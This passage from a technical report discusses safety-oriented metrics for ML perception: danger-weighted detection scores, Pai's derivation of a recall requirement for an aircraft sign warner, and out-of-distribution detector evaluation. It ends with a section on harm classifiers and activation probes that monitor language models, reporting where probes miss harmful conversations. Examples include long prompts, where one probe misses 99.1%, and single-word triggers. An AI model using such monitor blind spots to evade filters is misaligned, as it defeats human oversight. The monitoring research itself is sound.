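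Ceccarelli and Montecchi compared nine detectors on the cars in nuScenes, using 1,500 combinations of the three maximums. They ranked the detectors by a danger-weighted version of average precision and compared this ranking with the one from ordinary average precision. When a detection had to be within 0.5 m of the true position, the two rankings differed for 567 combinations. With a tolerance of 4 m, they differed for 1,425.

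Many of these changes probably involve nearly tied detectors. In one example, the two best detectors had ordinary average precisions of 0.722 and 0.717, and weighting reversed their order, with a gap of less than 0.001. The two camera-only detectors scored far below the others on both measures at that tolerance. The experiment, which did not include pedestrians, shows that weighting can change which detector a developer chooses, but not that the chosen detector would cause fewer accidents.

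### Who chooses the weights

The main objection to these metrics is that their results depend on a choice unrelated to the detector. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021) argues that a planner-based score may change drastically with a different planner. The planner may also have learnt from perfect object data, while a real one must handle a detector's typical mistakes. A PKL value is also hard to interpret without investigating how the planner failed. The weights of Ceccarelli and Montecchi are easier to inspect, but a developer who tries all 1,500 combinations could probably find one that favours a preferred detector.

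There is also evidence that planner-based scores can predict driving performance less well than ordinary detection metrics. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) compared metrics for object detectors with simulated driving results. A planner-based measure of displacement had a correlation of 0.78 with the overall driving score and 0.77 with the number of collisions, but metrics based on mAP correlated much more strongly with both. The measure was not PKL, and all the experiments used the same planner, so a different planner might give different results. Still, the finding is a good reason not to rely on a planner-based score alone.

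Supporters of these metrics can reply that ordinary recall also involves a choice of weights, because it counts every miss equally, which few people would defend for a car. The harm from a detection error depends on how the vehicle responds to it, so a score that depends on the planner is an advantage for a manufacturer that has already chosen one, although a software update to the planner would require new tests of the detector. Ceccarelli and Montecchi recommend setting the maximums according to the requirements of the application and then choosing the detector with the best score. If the developer fixes the maximums before seeing any results, they are also much harder to tune in a detector's favour.

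Safety-weighted metrics work better for comparing detectors than for setting a limit. A safety-weighted recall of 95% does not give the number of injuries per hour, and no simple calculation converts a PKL value into that number. Regulators avoid the problem by testing whether the whole vehicle brakes in time. A detector's miss rate within a stated distance is a cruder measure, but engineers can relate it to braking distance and the number of encounters.

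SMIRK's requirements already use a simple weight of this kind, since its miss rate counts only pedestrians within 50 m. This made the misses added by the OOD detector easier to see, because all of them were within that distance. The number of misses between 50 and 80 m stayed at 45. But a fixed distance can also exclude serious failures. With the OOD detector, SMIRK found 99.4% of children within 80 m and only 76% of those further away. At 70 km/h, the children beyond 80 m are more than four seconds away, so SMIRK would not yet have to brake for them. At 100 km/h, a car covers 111 m in four seconds, so many of these children would be within the distance at which SMIRK should respond.

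## An aircraft warning system: deriving recall from a safety objective

SMIRK's developers borrowed their 93% target from an example. Aircraft engineers usually start instead from the failure rate an aircraft can tolerate and work down to a requirement for each of its parts. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025), of NASA's Ames Research Center, extends this method to a neural network. The example is a camera system that looks for No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the crew before they enter a restricted area, such as a one-way taxiway or a road. The derived requirement is a recall of at least 0.90 on single images, but meeting this requirement keeps the aircraft safe only if the misses are spread out in a particular way.

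### From the aircraft to the sign detector

Engineers begin an aircraft safety assessment by rating how bad each failure would be. The worse the effect, the lower the probability they may allow. *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein et al., 2024) covers an earlier version of the system, and Pai keeps its main numbers. It rates the loss of the warning as minor, because the pilot is still the main safeguard and should see the sign anyway. US guidance allows a probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour for a minor failure.

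Of this allowance, 4 in 10,000 per flight was budgeted for missed signs. Dmitriev and colleagues assumed that an aircraft meets two No Entry signs per flight on average, which halves the budget to 2 in 10,000 for each sign. Pai states this objective per taxi operation, and the calculation counts each taxi operation as an approach to one sign.

The minor rating holds only while the system assists a pilot who is looking out for signs. If crews came to rely on the warning, a missed sign would be more dangerous and the objective would have to be stricter. The same design can also brake by itself, but Pai leaves that function out.

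Engineers normally apply such probabilities to hardware, which can break at random. They control software errors through the rigour of the development process instead, since a program with a bug fails every time it meets the same input. A trained network behaves like software in this respect, because the same image always produces the same output. Pai argues that a failure probability still makes sense, because the images that the network meets vary. If P(x) is the probability of meeting image x in use, then

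failure probability = Σ P(x), summed over all images x that the network gets wrong

A distribution shift changes P(x). The failure probability can therefore rise although nobody has altered the network.

### Twelve images and six detections

The system has about 1.2 seconds to find a sign. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.4 m/s), a pilot who takes three seconds to react covers 46 m, and braking at 6 m/s² takes another 20 m. Detection has to work from 85 m away, which leaves about 19 m for finding the sign. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of them, not necessarily consecutive. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more.

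Suppose that the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the other images. The number of misses then follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of failure is

P(failure) = Σ C(12, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(12 − k), summed from k = 7 to 12

C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 12 images are the misses. When p is 0.10, the term for seven misses is 792 × 0.1^7 × 0.9^5, or about 0.000047. The other five terms add about 0.000003, so the system fails to confirm about one sign in 20,000.

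The probability of failure reaches the objective of 0.0002 when p is about 0.124. Pai limits p to 0.10 to leave a margin, which means a recall of at least 0.90.

The number of detections needed for confirmation matters as much as the objective. The formula allows a miss rate of about 0.17 with five detections instead of six, and only about 0.08 with seven. Requiring fewer detections lowers the recall the network needs, but it also allows more false confirmations.

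Pai reports that Dmitriev and colleagues required five detections and allowed a miss rate of up to 0.19. They used a Poisson distribution, which is normally an approximation for rare events, but acknowledged that a binomial would be more precise. Pai considers their justification for these choices weak. In the binomial formula, a miss rate of 0.19 with five required detections gives a failure probability of about 0.0004, which is twice the objective but within the budget before it was halved. Two analyses of nearly the same system thus arrived at minimum recalls of 0.81 and 0.90 without needing any data from a detector.

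### What a small loss of recall does

Under the formula, recall can fall by 2.4 percentage points, from 0.90 to 0.876, before the failure probability exceeds the safety objective. If recall falls further, the failure probability rises steeply.

| Miss rate per image | Recall | Probability of failure | Compared with the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0000005 | 1/400 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00005 | 1/4 |
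| 0.124 | 0.876 | 0.0002 | Equal |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.0007 | 3 times |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.0039 | 20 times |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.039 | 190 times |

Raising the miss rate from 0.10 to 0.20 makes failure about 78 times as likely. Failure requires at least seven misses, so its probability grows roughly with the seventh power of the miss rate. Doubling the miss rate would multiply that probability by 2^7, or 128, but the actual factor is lower because hits also become less likely. For the same reason, the system looks extremely safe when recall is high.

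A ten-point loss is not unusual, since image classifiers lost more accuracy than that on the second ImageNet test set. If recall dropped from 0.90 to 0.80 at a new airport, the detector's failure probability would rise from a quarter of the objective to 20 times it, yet a developer who saw the drop in recall might call the detector slightly worse.

### When the misses come together

All these figures assume that a miss in one image doesn't make a miss in the next more likely. Pai acknowledges that this is false for video. The 12 images show the same sign in the same light within little more than a second. Whatever hides the sign in one image, such as glare or dirt, will probably hide it in the others, and SMIRK's misses were also clustered.

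At the extreme, the network could miss one sign in ten in every image of it and always detect the others. Recall would still be 0.90, but the system would fail at one sign in ten. In a milder and more realistic case, low sun raises the miss rate to 60% in 1% of approaches, and the miss rate is 9.5% in the others.

| How the misses fall | Recall | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, in 10% of images | 0.90 | 0.00005 |
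| In 60% of images for 1% of signs, and 9.5% for the rest | 0.90 | 0.0067 |
| In every image for 10% of signs, and never for the rest | 0.90 | 0.10 |

All three detectors meet the recall requirement, although the failure probability is 33 times the objective in the second row and 500 times in the third. If the misses were fully correlated, the system would need a recall of 0.9998 to meet the objective.

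Assuming that misses are independent also makes strict objectives look easy to meet. If the objective were 100 times stricter, at 2 in a million, the minimum recall given by the binomial formula would rise only from 0.88 to 0.94. With fully correlated misses, it would rise from 0.9998 to 0.999998.

Pai also limits the share of misses within each sequence of 12 to 0.187, the expected share plus one standard deviation, so a sequence with three misses exceeds the limit. A network with independent misses at a rate of 0.10 would exceed it in about 11% of sequences, and one that missed every tenth sign completely would exceed it in 10%. Counting sequences with seven or more misses would reveal which network was dangerous, but counting those over the limit would not.

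### How far Pai's defence holds

Pai defends the independence assumption by separating writing requirements from verifying them. Developers may use the binomial model only to write the requirements. To show that a finished system meets them, they have to test it on realistic, correlated image sequences. The requirements still include the original objective, a failure probability below 0.0002 for the whole component. A network with blind spots would violate that requirement even if its recall were 0.90.

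This is a good answer to the objection that the method would approve an unsafe system. Pai's rules require testing complete approaches to signs, and the correlated detector would fail such a test.

However, Pai makes two stronger claims that don't hold for recall. One is that the requirements meet the objective by construction, so any system that satisfies them is safe enough. The detector that misses every tenth sign has the required recall but is not safe enough. The claim is true only if the requirements to verify include the objective itself, and then the recall figure adds nothing to the proof.

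The other claim, that the requirements are the minimum needed, fails for a network that always misses the sign in the first four images, when the sign is still far away and small, and always finds it in the remaining eight. Its recall is 0.67, well below the limit, yet the system confirms every sign.

So a recall of 0.90 is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for safety. It is still a useful target during development, when engineers have plenty of labelled images but no finished system to test. A network with a recall of 0.70 probably needs more work, whatever the pattern of its misses. However, the safety case must be based on failures per approach.

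### How much testing the numbers require

Pai calculates how many images it takes to check the miss rate from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured average is likely to be from the true one. With n independent samples, the probability that the measured and true miss rates differ by more than ε is at most

δ = 2e^(−2nε²), which gives n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai chooses a δ of 0.001 and an ε of 0.012, half the gap between 0.10 and 0.124. These values require 26,393 samples. If the network's miss rate on that many images is 0.10, its true miss rate is very unlikely to exceed 0.112, which would still satisfy the objective if misses were independent.

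Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution, so it usually requires more samples than necessary. Pai notes that a normal approximation would give a smaller number, which works out to about 6,800 for the same tolerance. Both methods require independent samples. About 2,200 approaches with 12 images each would supply 26,393 images, but far fewer independent ones. Even measuring the miss rate exactly would not show whether the misses are clustered.

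Testing whole approaches avoids that difficulty. The bound used earlier for test sites, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), falls to 0.0002 when n is about 15,000. About 15,000 independent approaches with no failures would therefore support the objective at 95% confidence, regardless of how misses are distributed within each sequence. At two signs per flight, this would take about 7,500 flights.

A good system can fail this test. One with a true failure probability of 0.00005, a quarter of the objective, would still have a 53% chance of at least one failure in 15,000 approaches. After one failure, the developer would need about 23,700 approaches in total to support the same claim. The approaches also have to be independent, and thousands of passes by the same few signs would not be.

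Both calculations apply only to the conditions sampled. Suppose that one approach in 1,000 takes place in heavy snow, where the system always misses the sign. Snow alone would then cause a failure probability of 0.001, five times the objective. A representative sample of 15,000 approaches should include about 15 in snow, enough to expose the problem. A summer test campaign would include none, even if it were extended to 100,000 approaches.

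To address this, Pai proposes carefully defining the operating conditions, including abnormal and extreme inputs, and stating how long the mix of inputs should remain stable. The rest of the system would have to keep other inputs away from the network. Pai also proposes dividing the permitted error rate of 0.124 between abnormal images and ordinary new ones, but leaves the method to future work. Until there is such a method, the 0.90 applies to the conditions in the test data, with no separate allowance for worse ones.

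### False alerts are still missing

Pai's method does not yet cover false positives. It assumes that nothing in view could be mistaken for a No Entry sign, which Pai acknowledges makes the requirements too optimistic. In the fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, the budget of 2 in 10,000 covers any malfunction of the sign detector, including false positives, but Pai's calculation allots all of it to misses. Reserving some of it for false positives would leave less for misses and raise the required recall.

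False alerts also have far more opportunities to occur. An aircraft passes a No Entry sign about twice per flight, but the camera runs the whole time it taxis. If it taxis for ten minutes and the camera takes ten images per second, that gives 500 separate sequences of 12 images. If the network wrongly saw a sign in 10% of images, independently, the system would confirm a false sign in about 0.05% of sequences, or roughly one taxi operation in four. Real errors would probably cluster here as well, since an object that resembles the sign in one image will usually resemble it in the next.

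A limit on false alerts per taxi operation would be easier to relate to the crew's workload than a limit on precision, which depends on how many signs the aircraft passes. Pai suggests extending the binomial model to a multinomial one, which can handle more than two outcomes per image.

### What EASA asks for and leaves open

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for a similar chain of reasoning in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024). Applicants choose their own metrics, which need not include precision or recall, but where the safety assessment is quantitative, the metrics should give a conservative estimate of the probability of each kind of failure.

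In one approach that EASA describes, the applicant starts with the model's measured performance and adds a margin for the generalisation gap, the difference between the model's error on the development data and on new data. The applicant then converts the result into a failure probability and calculates how later processing, such as Pai's six-of-twelve rule, changes it.

The concept paper also contains a partial safeguard against correlated misses. EASA warns that error rates of this kind are averages, and advises applicants to identify operating conditions where errors are unusually high and address them, for instance by restricting the system's use. It also asks applicants to check that the errors of redundant components are uncorrelated. The same check would make sense for errors on successive images from one camera.

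EASA expects some combination of monitoring to detect inputs outside the operating conditions and functions to keep the aircraft safe when such inputs occur. It acknowledges that monitoring is much harder for images than for simple sensor readings.

The step from a test score to a failure probability remains unsettled, and EASA calls it challenging and subject to further investigation. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that applicants also have to provide quantifiable bounds on generalisation, and that an EASA-backed research project has been looking for practical ways to do this. EASA currently accepts no machine learning components at the two highest assurance levels for airborne equipment. The US Federal Aviation Administration has also begun with low-risk cases. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a network that recommends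 cruising altitudes to pilots, for which the agency and the manufacturer agreed on the necessary evidence case by case.

EASA is preparing more formal European rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (EASA, 2026). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments on these closed in March and that EASA has yet to respond to them. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper (EASA, 2026), which extends the guidance to advanced automation, where a human may not be present during the operation. It took comments on the new issue until August.

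Issue 02 also asks applicants to plan for degradation in service by defining metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods, but lets them choose the values. For the sign detector, failures per approach would be too rare to serve as the only alarm. A system exactly at its objective would miss 0.4 signs on average in 1,000 flights, so an operator could see no failures for a long time after the rate had doubled. Recall on single images would reveal a change sooner. No Entry signs stand at fixed places, so an operator could find the misses by comparing recordings with an airport map. Even if each approach counted as only one independent image, the 2,000 approaches in those flights would be enough to detect a fall in recall from 0.90 to 0.876. But a new blind spot that affected one sign in 1,000 would raise the failure rate to five times the objective while lowering recall by only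 about 0.1 percentage points, which is too little to detect in 2,000 approaches.

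## Judging out-of-distribution detectors by the errors they catch

An OOD detector, such as the one in SMIRK, scores how unfamiliar each input looks and rejects those that score above a threshold. This is meant to ensure that the main model's measured performance holds for the remaining inputs. Researchers usually judge a detector by how well it separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. However, harm comes from the main model's errors, which can occur on familiar inputs and don't occur on every unfamiliar one.

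### Scores that leave out the threshold

Researchers usually test a detector by mixing a model's ordinary test images with images from another dataset, for example CIFAR-10 with SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They report the detector's AUROC for telling the two sets apart. Many also report the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, which is the share of familiar images the detector rejects when its threshold is set to reject 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

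Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) point out in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that papers differ in which images they count as positives. If the familiar images are the positives, the false positive rate at 95% recall is the share of unfamiliar images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. One of their simulated detectors scores 46% when the unfamiliar images are the positives and 80% when the familiar images are.

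A more serious problem is that researchers compute these scores separately for each unfamiliar dataset, while a deployed detector needs one threshold for all inputs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested the detectors ODIN and SNGP at thresholds that rejected 5% of CIFAR-10 images.

| Unfamiliar images | ODIN: AUROC | ODIN: share missed | SNGP: AUROC | SNGP: share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.991 | 4.3% | 0.974 | 14.1% |
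| LSUN | 0.979 | 11.4% | 0.991 | 5.0% |
| SVHN | 0.899 | 50.9% | 0.991 | 5.0% |

At this threshold, ODIN accepted half of the house numbers despite an AUROC of 0.90. A stricter threshold, chosen with a separate unfamiliar dataset, cut that to 17% but made ODIN reject 20% of the familiar images.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC) as an additional metric. They plot the false positive rate and the miss rate against the threshold, for scores between 0 and 1, and average the areas under the two curves:

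AUTC = (area under false positive rate + area under miss rate) / 2

A lower AUTC is better. Two simulated detectors with a perfect AUROC have AUTCs of 0.05 and 0.43. The first gives familiar and unfamiliar images very different scores, so a wide range of thresholds would work. The second works only if the threshold is almost exactly right.

AUTC has a weakness that follows from its formula. The area under the false positive rate equals the average score of the familiar images, and the area under the miss rate equals one minus the average score of the unfamiliar ones. So

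AUTC = (1 − gap between the two average scores) / 2

Suppose a detector gives every familiar image a score of 0.45 and every unfamiliar one 0.55. It makes no mistakes at a threshold of 0.5, but its AUTC (lower is better) is 0.45. Another detector gives only scores of 0 or 1 and is wrong about 10% of each group. Despite its errors, it has a much better AUTC of 0.10. Similarly, on Tiny ImageNet, SNGP had the better AUTC (0.26 against 0.34) but missed three times as many images at the 5% threshold.

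Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling the scores changes AUTC. They recommend also reporting both error rates at one fixed threshold, chosen without using the unfamiliar test data.

### What a perfect detector would miss

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) asked how much safety a perfect OOD detector would provide. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as familiar data, with two networks for each, and paired each test set with each of nine unfamiliar sets, which gave 54 combinations. Three of the unfamiliar sets contained classes the network had never seen, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated test images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to cause errors.

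Since they knew where every image came from, they could simulate a detector that rejected all the unfamiliar images and none of the familiar ones. They then measured its recall and precision in finding the network's errors.

For new classes, a perfect detector had 100% precision, because a network can't be right about a class that is not among its possible answers. But the detector's median recall over the 18 experiments was below 93%, so in at least half of them it missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them on familiar images. For altered images and attacks, recall was even lower, and precision fell too because the detector rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

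Guérin and colleagues give accuracies for one CIFAR-10 network that show how this happens. Suppose the network gets 63 of 1,000 original images wrong and also receives 1,000 brightened images. A perfect OOD detector rejects all the brightened ones.

| Brightness factor | Accuracy on brightened images | Errors stopped | Share of rejected outputs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 196 of 259 (76%) | 20% |
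| 3 | 55.2% | 448 of 511 (88%) | 45% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 621 of 684 (91%) | 62% |

At a factor of 2, the detector discards 804 correct outputs to stop 196 wrong ones. Engineers call this a loss of availability, meaning the system is less often ready to deliver a correct service.

The 93% also depends on how common the new classes are in the test. If they make up a share q of the inputs, and the model is wrong on a share e of familiar ones, a perfect detector stops this share of all errors:

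q / (q + (1 − q)e)

If the error rate e on familiar inputs is 7%, new classes account for 93% of errors when they make up half the inputs, 61% when they make up a tenth, and 13% when they make up a hundredth. Where new classes are rare, most errors are on familiar inputs, and better OOD detection can't prevent them.

### Making the model's errors the target

Guérin and colleagues propose judging a monitor by whether it rejects the inputs on which the model is wrong, a task they call out-of-model-scope detection. If f(x) is the model's output for input x and Ω(x) is the correct answer, the model's scope is the set of inputs for which f(x) = Ω(x). A perfect monitor rejects exactly the inputs outside that set. With this definition, nobody has to decide how bright an image must be before it counts as unfamiliar, but the set of inputs the monitor should reject changes whenever developers retrain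 the model.

Most existing OOD detectors can do this task without modification, so researchers only need to score them differently. The new scoring affects which detector ranks best. When Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors in pairs on the 54 combinations, the results for finding errors differed from those for finding unfamiliar images. Outside-the-Box, which rejects an input if the network's internal features fall outside the range seen in training, had the highest recall for errors but not for unfamiliar images.

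They also fitted a simple version of Outside-the-Box using only the training images that the network had classified correctly. Its average recall for errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77, so it still missed nearly a quarter of them, and its precision stayed at about 0.68.

Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) had already scored monitors on both tasks in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*. When a monitor rejected a familiar image that the model had misclassified, they counted the rejection as a false positive for OOD detection but a success for the system. They tested three monitors on 79 datasets and concluded that none was more accurate than a random monitor.

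### Why unfamiliarity still matters

The main argument for OOD detection is that nobody can label a model's errors on inputs that nobody anticipated. Guérin and colleagues say errors are easy to count because the datasets have labels, but this applies only to data already collected. A monitor could catch nearly every error in such a test and still accept a kind of object that was missing from it. Guérin and colleagues partly address this by recommending that researchers include unfamiliar data when they test error detection, which they say researchers rarely do.

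A review by Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, gives another reason. A safety case covers only the stated operating conditions, so its evidence no longer applies once a vehicle leaves them, even if the model happens to be right.

Knowing why an input is unfamiliar also helps engineers choose a remedy, and an error count alone would not show the reason. Hodge and colleagues describe a traffic sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operating conditions, so the car should not be relying on it there. A rare European sign is within those conditions but may be missing from the training data, in which case the developers need more images.

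An unfamiliar input can still be safe, and Hodge and colleagues criticise papers that treat unfamiliar inputs as unsafe. Their example is a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should work equally well under black ceilings, but a detector that reacts to any visual change would stop it there. They recommend measurable requirements, such as a maximum false positive rate at a given true positive rate. In a safety-critical system, they consider a low miss rate more important than a high AUROC, although too many false alarms would slow the system and make operators distrust it.

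### Risk and coverage

A risk-coverage curve shows how many errors a monitor removes and how many outputs it discards. At each threshold, coverage is the share of inputs that the monitor accepts, and risk is the error rate among those accepted.

Suppose a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 inputs, and its monitor rejects 200 inputs, including 70 of the errors. Coverage is 80%, and risk falls from 10% to 30/800, or 3.75%. Rejecting 200 inputs at random would leave the risk at about 10%, while a perfect monitor would reach zero risk at 90% coverage.

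A system with low risk can still be unsafe, because harm also depends on what happens after a rejection. In this example, the monitor stops 70 errors by rejecting 200 inputs, so it is worth using only if an error does more than about 2.9 times as much harm as a rejection. A rejection may do little harm if it hands the case to a doctor. But when SMIRK rejected a real pedestrian, it did not brake, so the rejection was as dangerous as a miss.

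### Testing two requirements on unfamiliar roads

In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) used risk and coverage to set requirements for three networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person or another class. All three were trained on Cityscapes, a set of images mostly from German cities. As example safety requirements, Henriksson and colleagues assumed a maximum risk of 15% and a minimum coverage of 50%, then looked for a rejection threshold that satisfied both.

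Their unfamiliarity score was the Mahalanobis distance. For a pixel with network output o, it is

distance = √((o − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (o − μ))

Here μ is the average output for correctly labelled training pixels of the predicted class, and S is the covariance matrix describing how those outputs vary together. A given deviation from the average therefore counts for more in a direction where the outputs normally vary little.

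Risk was one minus intersection over union, the number of true positives divided by the total of true positives, false positives and misses. The results below show the coverage left when each network met the 15% risk limit.

| Images | PSPNet | DeepLab with MobileNet | DeepLab with ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation set | 99.2% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360 training set (Karlsruhe) | 94.6% | 62.2% | 98.3% |
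| KITTI-360 validation set (Karlsruhe) | 86.2% | 46.4% | 93.5% |
| A2D2 (south-east Germany) | 0.3% | 0.01% | 42.7% |
| BDD100K (United States) | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| BDD100K (Israel) | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.07% |

Every network passed on Cityscapes. On KITTI-360, only the MobileNet version failed, and only on the validation set. None passed on A2D2 or BDD100K, although the ResNet version would have reached 50% coverage on A2D2 with a risk limit of 15.24%. On BDD100K, the best network would have needed a limit of 28.59%.

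The monitor worked worst where the networks made the most errors. Its AUROC was 0.88 or 0.89 on the Cityscapes validation set, but between 0.54 and 0.73 on BDD100K. On several datasets, stricter thresholds increased PSPNet's risk, because they removed correctly classified pixels rather than misclassified ones.

Even the passes are best-case results, because Henriksson and colleagues set the range of thresholds separately for each image, which they acknowledge would be infeasible in a moving car. Some of the failures may also have causes other than unfamiliar roads, since the datasets differ in camera angle and A2D2 divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes does.

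Another weakness of the coverage requirement is that it counts all pixels equally. Pedestrians often occupy a small part of an image, so a monitor could reject all their pixels and still have coverage above 90%. A safety requirement would need a separate minimum coverage for pedestrians.

### Estimating accuracy from the detector's output

OOD detectors can also help estimate a model's accuracy in use without new labels. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025) propose a method for this in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*. They first estimate how much of the recent data is unfamiliar. If the detector has recall r and false positive rate f, and it flags a share m of the inputs, the unfamiliar share is

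p = (m − f) / (r − f)

They then combine the model's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar validation data:

estimated accuracy = (1 − p) × familiar accuracy + p × unfamiliar accuracy

One of their models, for camera-trap photographs, was 87% accurate on familiar validation images and 31% accurate on unfamiliar ones. Suppose a detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% flags 26% of the images. Then p, the share of unfamiliar images, is 20%, and the estimated accuracy is 76%, while an ordinary validation report would still give 87%.

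Across five datasets, the estimates were typically within 1 to 10 percentage points of the true accuracy. When unfamiliar data were rare, the estimates were usually no better than assuming that accuracy was the same as on familiar data. At higher rates of unfamiliar data, the estimates often had errors at least ten times smaller than that assumption did.

These results may be optimistic, because Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues used the best of six detectors for each dataset. An operator would have to choose a detector before knowing what the unfamiliar data looked like. Typicality, one of the six, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its recall and specificity) of 0.89 on one dataset but no more than 0.57 on the others. The estimate of p is also unstable when the detector is weak. On the hardest dataset, the best detector had a balanced accuracy of 0.61, so r − f was 0.22, and an error of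 one percentage point in the flagged share would change the estimate by about 4.5 points.

The method also assumes that the model is about equally accurate on all unfamiliar data. A model for finding polyps in colonoscopy images had an accuracy of 74% on one outside dataset and 33% on another. If developers used the first to calibrate the method and half the images in use resembled the second, the estimate would be about 20 points too high, even with a perfect OOD detector.

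## Filters and monitors for language models

OOD detectors flag anything unfamiliar. Companies that run language models usually need a more specific classifier, one that flags requests or answers that could cause harm. Some of these classifiers read the text of the request or answer. Others, called activation probes, read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

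A developer can prompt a general language model to judge each conversation, or train a dedicated moderation model (a guard model). A probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the main model has already computed. In its simplest form, it multiplies the activations for each token (a word or part of a word) by learned weights, then averages the results over the whole text.

### Very rare positives

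Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter has a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 1%. In a million requests, the filter catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so its precision is below 1%. When harmful requests are this rare, precision depends almost entirely on the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | Catches | Misses | False alarms | Precision |
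|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 10 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 10 | 100 | 47% |

Recall is hard to measure on real traffic when harmful requests are this rare. Reviewers would have to read about a million requests to find 100 harmful ones. If they read 10,000 random requests that the filter let through, they would find 0.1 harmful ones on average. Developers therefore measure recall on collections of harmful requests that experts wrote or researchers gathered, and these may differ from what users send.

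The false positive rate is much easier to measure. Nearly every flag is false, so the share of traffic that the filter flags (1.009% here) almost equals the false positive rate, and an operator can estimate that rate without labelling anything.

### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

Researchers often fix the false positive rate, typically at 1%, and report the recall at that rate, because the false positive rate determines how many innocent users a filter affects. This recall is a better measure of how a filter would perform in deployment than AUROC is. False positive rates below 1% cover only a hundredth of the ROC curve's width, so a classifier can have low recall there and still have a high AUROC.

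McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found a gap of this kind. They trained probes to recognise conversations in which a language model's output could have serious consequences, such as those about medical or investment advice. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical transcripts, conversations in which a model uses tools, and prompts about mental health.

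The probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe found only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language model tested found 55%. If positives were as rare as in the example above, the probe would catch 43 of the 100 positives and raise 10,000 false alarms.

Results also varied between datasets. The probes' recall at 1% was low on all except the medical transcripts. McKenzie and colleagues had kept two datasets entirely out of development. On one, the probes beat every language model except the largest. On the other, which was about mental health, they did worse than nearly all the language models, and the researchers do not know why. Single words caused some errors. One probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency".

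These tests may be easier than real use, because GPT-4o also labelled the test data and McKenzie and colleagues discarded the conversations it labelled ambiguous. Some of the datasets are also too small for the metric. The smallest has 86 test conversations, half of them low-stakes, so a single false alarm gives a false positive rate of 2.3%, and a 1% limit allows none. Stricter limits need far more data. To show with 95% confidence that a false positive rate is below 0.01%, a developer needs about 30,000 harmless examples with no false alarms.

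A higher false positive rate is acceptable if a flag only sends the conversation to a second classifier that uses more compute. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that 20% to 40% could be reasonable here. The second classifier would then process 200,000 to 400,000 of every million requests, and it could not catch anything the probe missed.

McKenzie and colleagues also tested a version that sent the second classifier only the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median. It often did better than either classifier alone. But half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median was near the boundary between high-stakes and ordinary conversations. In traffic with one high-stakes conversation in 10,000, the median would lie among ordinary requests, far from the difficult cases. They do not recommend this rule for a deployed system.

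### When the threshold no longer fits

Researchers can pick whichever threshold gives a 1% false positive rate on their labelled test data, but an operator has to set the threshold in advance. The false positive rate can then change as the harmless traffic changes.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind measured this effect on monitors that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each probe's threshold on short prompts, then tested it on other short prompts and on very long ones that included whole code repositories. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The prompted language model in the last row gives a decision directly, so it has no threshold to set.

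| Monitor | False positives, short | False positives, long | Misses, short | Misses, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention-trained probe, highest scores | 1.9% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token average | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
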